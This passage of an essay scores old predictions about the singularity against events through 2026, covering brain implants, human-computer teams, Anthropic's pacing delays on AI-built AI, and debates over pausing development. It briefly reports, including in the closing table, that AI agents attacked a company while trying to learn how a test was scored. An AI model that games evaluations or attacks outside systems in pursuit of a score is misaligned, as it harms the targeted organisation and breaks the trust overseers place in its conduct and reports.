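The direct connections between brains and computers that Stephen Hawking and Vinge hoped for have improved, but slowly. In *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*, Willett and colleagues (2023) decoded 62 words a minute from the brain signals of a woman who could no longer speak clearly, compared with about 160 in normal speech. Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, had put its implant into only about a dozen people by September 2025. These devices help paralysed patients greatly, but like the implants Brooks described in 2000, they restore lost abilities and don't make anyone cleverer. Nobody has built the nanobots Kurzweil wanted to send into the brain.

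Vinge was more successful with a more modest kind of amplification, in which people work with computers. He wrote that a person with a PhD and a good workstation already made a formidable team, and he suggested letting such teams play in chess tournaments. In 2005 two amateurs with ordinary computers won an online tournament in which grandmasters also had computers to help them. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little. If Anthropic's researchers get twelve times as much done with Claude's help, they are the best example yet of the partnership Vinge and Good expected. But they are using Claude to build a better Claude, so this route to superhuman intelligence also depends on advances in AI.

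Relinquishment has hardly been tried. No government or leading laboratory has given up building more capable AI. OpenAI did pause some training after it discovered the attack on Hugging Face, as Сизов reported. Anthropic said in June that it would be good for the world to have the option to slow down or temporarily pause, according to The Decoder. In September Amodei called for a slower pace but wrote that this did not mean halting training. In November he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Vinge made nearly the same prediction about bans in 1993, and it remains untested because so many people find it convincing.

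Anthropic has, however, adopted a small rule of the kind Kurzweil called fine-grained relinquishment. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the state of the art, it won't use that model for research on making later models more capable, though it can still use it for everything else. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic is also delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

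Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, struggled to express how inadequate he found this. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. He supposes that, once self-improvement takes off, it might take six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level. The 14-day waits would then total 84 days, while waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. The longer waits would allow time for some useful research, but only if the other companies waited too.

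Hanson had expected concrete signs of trouble in time, and the economist Joshua Gans had likewise argued for waiting until there was evidence of harm. After reading about the Hugging Face attack, Gans wrote in *It's worse* (2026) that the moment to act had come much faster than he had imagined, and that "we don't have good options for dealing with it". The warning they expected has therefore come, but their plan also required someone to have a remedy ready by then.

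### The predictions, marked

| Prediction | Result by December 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Good: an ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not, before 2001 | Failed | None exists yet |
| Yudkowsky, 2000: AI by 2010, preferably 2005 | Failed | His institute never built one, and neither did anyone else by then |
| Vinge: superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Undecided | Machines surpass people in some fields, and four years remain |
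| Voss: human-level AI in 5 to 30 years from 2000 | Undecided | AI still fails at much ordinary paid work |
| Kurzweil: the brain reverse-engineered by 2031 | Undecided | He will probably miss, since a complete wiring map exists only for much smaller brains |
| Kurzweil: human-level AI by 2029 | Undecided | It looks plausible, though by a different route |
| Minsky, at third hand: real AI in about 2073 | Undecided | It looks much too late |
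| AI researchers surveyed in 2016: no superintelligence within ten years | Borne out | The ten years ended in March 2026 |
| Good: machines will help to design better machines | Borne out | Claude leads about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research |
| Good: this will set off an explosion | Undecided | The pace has roughly doubled once, under human direction |
| Hanson: many competitors, and visible trouble in time | Undecided | Both have appeared, but nobody knows whether it is in time |
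| Wiener: machines will pursue the score at the expense of the purpose | Borne out | Agents attacked a company while trying to learn how a test was scored |
| Yudkowsky: a superintelligence with slightly wrong goals would be fatal | Undecided | No superintelligence exists to test it |
| Hall: people will struggle to give machines a grasp of morality | Failed | Models learned it from human writing, though they don't always act on it |
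| Vinge: linking people to computers is an easier road than AI | Failed | Implants restore lost abilities while AI has raced ahead |
| Joy's critics: the world won't agree to relinquish | Borne out | The nearest thing so far is a wait of 14 days at one company |
| Vinge: a ban would only let someone else get there first | Undecided | Nobody has tried one |
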